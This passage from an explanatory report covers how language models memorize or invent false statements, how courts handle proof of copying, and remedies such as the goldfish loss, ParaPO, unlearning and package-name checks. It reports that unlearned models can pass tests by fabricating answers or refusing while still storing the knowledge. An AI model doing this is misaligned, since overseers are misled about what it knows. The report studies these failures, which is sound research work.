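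Retraining a model without the disputed text would give the most direct evidence of whether that text caused the output. Only the developer could do this for a commercial model, and the cost would exceed the value of almost any claim. Searching the full training corpus is more practical, and American courts can order a developer to open its training data to the other side's experts. Even if the experts found the false statement word for word, they would still have to prove that it caused the output.

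Proving that a model invented a statement is even harder than proving that it copied one, but defamation and data protection cases rarely require that proof. To shift some of the blame, a developer might want to prove that its model copied an accusation from a named website. It would need the same evidence of copying that rights-holders need against it.

### Who has to prove it when the corpus is secret

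Whoever alleges copying normally has to prove it. GEMA asked the court to relax this rule. It argued that when a text goes into a system and the same text comes out, a judge should presume that the system stored it, because the claimant can't see what happens in between. Comparing the lyrics with the outputs convinced the court, but GEMA also had the advantage that its texts were known to be in the training data.

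Like Company alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, but Szpunar found nothing to support this. He therefore advised the court not to answer the questions about training, though he added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. According to Hong of Courthouse News, Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that one cannot completely rule out a statistical system reproducing text, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

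Cornelißen reports that Szpunar refers rights-holders to the EU's AI Act if they want to check whether a developer respected their objection to training. The act requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. This summary can show that a developer used a news archive or a web crawl, but it is unlikely to show whether a particular article was included, let alone whether the model memorized it.

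A bill backed by some French legislators would presume that AI providers have used cultural content unless they prove otherwise. Bothorel's *Amendement N° 24*, which cites the Munich judgment, proposed replacing this presumption with a sentence allowing courts to treat memorization in a language model as reproduction. The amendment would settle a point of law in favour of rights-holders, but they would still have to prove the facts.

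The case for presuming that a work was used in training is that only developers know what they trained on, and an author cannot object to a use that nobody discloses. GEMA complained that developers do not notify rights-holders before or after using a work, and that OpenAI treated its training data as a trade secret during the lawsuit. Developers can answer that it is hard to prove a text is absent from billions of documents, particularly when copies circulate on sites the author has never heard of. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, counts a presumption of use among the major barriers to developing AI. He points out that copyright still applies to what a finished system generates, so creators keep some protection even where training is unrestricted.

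A presumption of copying that took effect only after a claimant had produced a long and distinctive match would spare developers from having to answer every suspicion. It would work for a song or a long article, where the output itself can be evidence of copying. It would do little for someone whose private telephone number a chatbot has given out, because ten digits are too few to rule out chance. Data protection law is more useful there, because the GDPR requires the organization that controls personal data to demonstrate that it complies with the rules, including the duty of accuracy. The regulator can therefore question the company that holds the corpus.

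## What reduces copying, what reduces invention, and where they conflict

A company that wants to stop a false output needs to know where it came from. Suppressing memorized text doesn't prevent a model from guessing and can even cause it to guess. The table matches remedies to the four origins.

| Origin | Remedies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copied falsehood | Correct or remove the source pages, edit the model, check the output | Other copies of the error remain in the corpus |
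| Misplaced copy | Check the output against a registry, retrieve current information | The source is correct, so it needs no correction |
| Recombination | Retrieve the whole record, check all its parts together | Each part may pass a check by itself |
| Invention | Retrieve the missing fact, reward the model for declining | The model may also decline questions it could answer |

Some methods, such as removing duplicates from the corpus or blocking long matches in the output, reduce copying of both true and false text. They mostly act on passages much longer than a package name.

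### Removing duplicates and skipping tokens

Models memorize a text better the more often it appears, so developers delete repeated documents before training. Lightly edited copies are harder to find than exact ones, and the deletion experiments showed that they can be enough for a model to learn the text. Copied falsehoods can also remain, because a program that looks for duplicate documents would keep different papers that all contain "vegetative electron microscopy".

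Deduplication need not make a model less accurate. A thousand copies of one press release contain no more facts than a single copy, and deduplication would keep separate articles about the same event. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues showing that pruning the training data can help a model use its limited capacity for storing facts.

With the *goldfish loss*, from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), the model reads every token during training, but the training program ignores its predictions for some of them. A rule based on the preceding tokens decides which ones, so the program ignores the same tokens whenever a passage recurs. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original.

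*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on books from Project Gutenberg, using a score that reaches 1 when the output contains the whole original in order. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with the goldfish loss, which skipped 2 percent of tokens, stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests, sometimes better. *Apertus* (2025) recommends the same 2 percent rate but notes that memorization still rose slightly in the 8-billion-weight model for the most repeated texts.

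The goldfish loss also worked on much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it while continuing to train models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia pages, this time skipping half the tokens. Exact reproduction fell to about the level for pages left out of that training. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already learned the skipped tokens from Wikipedia in its original training. The goldfish loss is therefore best used from the start of training.

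In the original study, models that skipped a quarter of their tokens learned less from the same amount of text, but they caught up when they trained on more.

When the method skips 2 percent of tokens, it offers little protection against short fabrications. A six-token name has an 89 percent chance (0.98⁶) of containing no skipped token, so the model can usually learn it whole. For a 500-token passage, the chance is about 0.004 percent. The test scores also don't show whether a model that loses its place in a memorized passage continues with something false.

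### Blocking and discouraging exact copies

An output filter leaves the model unchanged and checks each new token against an index of the training corpus. If the token would complete a run of, say, 50 tokens found in the corpus, the filter blocks that token and the model picks another.

Filters that block exact copies of 50 or more tokens are usually criticized for letting near-copies through. A passage with one token changed in every 50 would pass, although 98 percent of it is copied. Lowering the limit soon blocks ordinary language. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) found that 99 percent of the 5-grams in stories by Llama 3.1 8B also occur in the Pile, so a limit of five tokens would stop almost every sentence. A filter can also create errors by changing a word in a correct quotation or a digit in a correct telephone number.

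Chen and colleagues tried to train the habit of copying out of the model. They collected 16,000 passages that the model could reproduce almost exactly and had another model paraphrase them. They then trained the first model to prefer each paraphrase to the original. They measured copying, recall of famous books and poems, and general knowledge in the same models, and compared their method, ParaPO, with unlearning a set of books:

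| Llama 3.1 8B | Web passages copied (percent) | Book passages copied (percent) | Famous texts recalled (percent) | Knowledge test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4 | 15.6 | 26.5 | 64.0 |
| After unlearning the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 64.0 |
| After ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 61.2 |

Unlearning the books nearly eliminated copying from them but had much less effect on copying from the web. ParaPO reduced both, but the model almost lost the ability to recite a famous text on request. If a user asks for the opening of a novel and the model presents a paraphrase as the original, it has given a false quotation. The knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions, so the small drop in scores is weak evidence of how often the model would make things up in its own words.

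ParaPO also barely reduced short matches. In creative writing, the share of 11-grams found in the Pile fell from 17.3 to 12.9 percent, but the share of 5-grams hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to depart from a memorized text only after reproducing a fair amount of it. If so, it would already have copied a short string such as a package name in full.

### Unlearning and invented substitutes

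Unlearning is meant to remove particular text or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If the model loses the knowledge but still tends to answer questions about it, it may invent the answers.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods with questions about biology. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the material to be forgotten. After RMU, a model asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of cardiovascular risks, made up a description. The unlearned model had lost much of the knowledge, but it declined or expressed uncertainty on only 1.36 percent of questions about the forgotten material, compared with 1.85 percent for the original. Some of its other answers could be garbled or correct by luck rather than invented.

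Apparent admissions of ignorance can also be misleading. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Models that had unlearned text through gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable, chose this option very often. But they chose it about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose either sentence only about as often as they would by chance.

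Training a model to say "I don't know" can also hide knowledge without removing it. One such model declined many open questions but still picked the right answers in multiple-choice tests. When Gu and colleagues combined this kind of training with the unlearning method RMU, the model declined 63.4 percent of questions at first, but only 26.2 percent both at first and when asked again. Their own method, ReVa, steers the model's internal activity on forgotten subjects towards its state when it declines a question. With ReVa and RMU, the model declined 60.9 percent at first and 45.4 percent both times. With ReVa and another unlearning method, BLUR, it declined 64.3 percent at first and 63.0 percent both times.

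*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) gives a similar warning about models that process images as well as text. If the only test is whether the unwanted answer disappears, a model can pass by making something up or by refusing to reveal information it still stores.

Harsher unlearning avoids some substitute answers but damages other knowledge. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) note that if "physicist" is suppressed in "Einstein was a physicist", a model might call him a scientist or a dancer instead. When they used gradient ascent to remove facts about five invented authors, accuracy on questions about other invented authors fell by 47 percentage points, to 23 percent. Adding ordinary training on the text they wanted the model to retain limited the loss to 2 points.

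Even removing the data completely would not prevent a model from making up answers. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, points out that a model retrained without the data may give plausible wrong answers because it lacks the evidence. It may also keep giving the original answer if the same information appears elsewhere in its training data.

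These results support the worry that suppressing a memory can lead to invention, but they come mainly from tests of factual knowledge. Removing a private telephone number could be more serious, because a model that replaced it with random digits could easily produce another person's number. The model has to learn to give no number at all.

### Quoting, looking up and declining

Some methods try to reduce invention by making a model rely more on memorized text. An "According to" prompt tells the model to answer according to a source such as Wikipedia, which is meant to bring out wording it learned there. Quote-Tuning generates several answers, measures how much of each appears word for word in a trusted corpus, and trains the model to favor the ones that quote more.

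This is almost the reverse of ParaPO, and an output filter would block the long quotations that Quote-Tuning rewards. Chen and colleagues' results show the conflict within a single model. They trained a version of Tulu 3, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1, to follow an instruction that either allowed or discouraged copying:

| Instruction | Web passages copied (percent) | Famous texts recalled (percent) | Knowledge and reasoning score |
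|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before this training | 19.9 | 28.0 | 73.9 |
| Copying allowed | 16.1 | 27.5 | 72.7 |
| Copying discouraged | 7.6 | 10.5 | 72.5 |

With the instruction, a developer can choose recall or originality for each task, but not both at once. The last column is nearly constant, which suggests that the conflict is mostly about exact wording. A model can give the correct date of a battle in a new sentence, which satisfies both a fact-checker and a copyright filter. But quotations, telephone numbers and package names have to be reproduced exactly.

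An answer that quotes more can still be false, because the corpus may contain the falsehood or the quotation may come from a document about somebody else. "According to" prompts and Quote-Tuning are safer with a carefully checked corpus than with the whole web.

Retrieval adds search results to the prompt to supply information that the model lacks or remembers badly. This should help with outdated answers, such as Tokyo for the latest Summer Olympics, and with facts missing from the training data. But the model can still garble the retrieved text or repeat an error in it. It can also reproduce a retrieved article too closely, which is still copying even though the words didn't come from the model's weights.

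If retrieval finds nothing, the model should decline. Training can encourage this by changing how it scores answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs w points. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p)w > 0, or p > w/(1 + w)

If wrong answers lose no points, any guess with a chance of being right is worthwhile. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. When neither the corpus nor a search supplies a fact, declining to answer is the only reliable way to avoid the errors behind the singleton-rate bound.

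This scoring depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model's errors can be familiar human misconceptions rather than random guesses. A model that has learned a misconception well could have confidence far above the 75 percent threshold and still be wrong. This may explain some of the errors that persisted in Kim and colleagues' tests even when the model could decline to answer.

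### Correcting sources and editing models

Correcting the source is the obvious remedy for a copied falsehood, and it largely worked in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. But other pages may repeat the error, and a model that has already learned it is harder to correct, as Tian and Rizoiu found when they retrained a model on the true capitals.

Model editing changes a small part of a trained model. It was designed mainly for single facts, such as replacing one capital with another, but a programming task has no single right package to substitute for a false one. BOUND, the method in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), therefore edits a model's general preference for real package names over false ones. It finds the parts of the network that most affect this preference, adds small adjustable components there, and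 trains them to favour the real packages and suppress the false ones.

In one example, Llama 3.1 recommended `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr` for a Python task involving weather data. `ecmwfr` is a real R package, so it may well be a misplaced copy, while `pyeawr` looks invented. BOUND treats both as false names to suppress and does not require identifying their origins.

BOUND reduced the rate of false names by 79.9 percent on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4 percent on new ones. The reduction was smaller on other tasks, at 34.0 percent when models recommended installation commands and 12.8 percent when they wrote code.

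### Package names as a test case

Package names are unusually good for testing remedies because a public registry lists nearly all the valid answers. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that uses such a list to prevent false names while the model is writing. When the program detects an installation command such as `pip install`, it gives zero probability to every token that can't lead to a name on the Python index, which had 706,618 entries at the time.

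Suppose the list contained only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`, and the model was about to recommend `google-protobuf`. That name is wrong, though it resembles the valid import path `google.protobuf`. Once the model had written "google-", the program would let it continue only with "auth" or "cloud-storage", so it would have to name a real package other than `protobuf`, the one the user needs.

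In tests on five models, PackMonitor reduced the rate of false names in installation commands to zero. Without it, the rates ranged from 3.3 to 8.4 percent. Generating an answer took 7 to 28 percent longer with PackMonitor. The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, didn't change, but this was a weak test because such problems rarely call for installation commands. PackMonitor ignores import lines, where Ravichander and colleagues found false names.

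A rate of zero means only that every name was on the list. If an attacker has already registered a name that models tend to invent, PackMonitor will allow it. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with PackMonitor, compared with 1,004 without it. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the packages suited the task.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to avoid false package names without checking a registry during use. The method, Adaptive Unlearning, repeatedly asks a model for packages, looks up its answers, and trains it to make the false names less likely and the valid ones more likely. It also rewords the prompts so that the model doesn't just memorize corrections. For a task about web frameworks, the probabilities of the false names `wsgi` and `asgi` fell, while those of the valid names `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose. WSGI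 and ASGI are real technical standards, so the model may have copied their names from its training data and misused them as package names.

The replacements were essential in the smaller of the two models tested. Suppressing false names alone lowered the rate from 21.2 to 12.4 percent, and reinforcing valid names alone lowered it to 12.1 percent. Doing both cut it to 2.6 percent. This fits the unlearning results, since a model that has to answer does better if it learns what to write instead. The rate could be higher on new tasks, because the test prompts were rewordings of the 20 tasks used in training. Like PackMonitor, Adaptive Unlearning is vulnerable when attackers register false names, and it would also train the model to prefer them.

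The table gives results for both methods and for fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples without false names. The prompts differed, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and model | False names, before and after (percent) | Programming score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4 to 0 | 72.6 to 72.6 |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1 to 2.7 | 72.6 to 45.7 |
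| Adaptive Unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2 to 2.6 | 67.0 to 68.6 |
| Adaptive Unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.8 to 6.1 | 77.4 to 73.2 |

A broader comparison, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested seven defences on eight small models in four programming languages. Retrieval from package registries produced the lowest rate of false package names in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and cut the average rate from 29.7 to 18.1 percent. But in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with the JavaScript index or the way their program searched it.

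They also scored how well the recommended packages matched the task, because a model can avoid false names by recommending almost nothing. Among the defences with both scores, greedy decoding had the best balance. It reduced the average rate of false names only to 25.6 percent, but its recommendations matched the task best. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, which removes some random guesses but can't remove a false name that is the most probable answer.

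In a further test, prompts told the models to install packages that did not exist. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate of false names under ordinary conditions, but its rates rose by an average of 47.8 percentage points in this test. Retrieval or self-refinement, in which the model reviews and revises its own answer, gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. With retrieval, Gemma 3 4B still gave false names 11.4 percent of the time in Python, compared with 77.2 percent without a defence. Methods that only change how the model picks tokens were unreliable here because they do not check whether the package in the prompt exists.

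### Checking one suspicious output

Someone with a single suspicious answer can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Confirm that the answer is false. Look in more than one registry or database, and treat a failed lookup as unknown until someone has checked it by hand.
2. Look for the words in the prompt and in any web pages the system retrieved. If possible, ask again with web search off.
3. Repeat and reword the question, and allow the model to say that it doesn't know. If the answer stays the same, it is worth tracing.
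4. Search the training corpus for the exact string, then for near-copies and separate parts. If the corpus is secret, search public text from before the model's training cutoff.
5. Read the matching documents to see whether they contain the same falsehood or a correct statement from another context.
6. For a short match, check whether similar strings that the model did not produce are just as easy to find.
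7. If the cause still matters and the model is open, compare it with a version trained without the matching documents and their near-copies.
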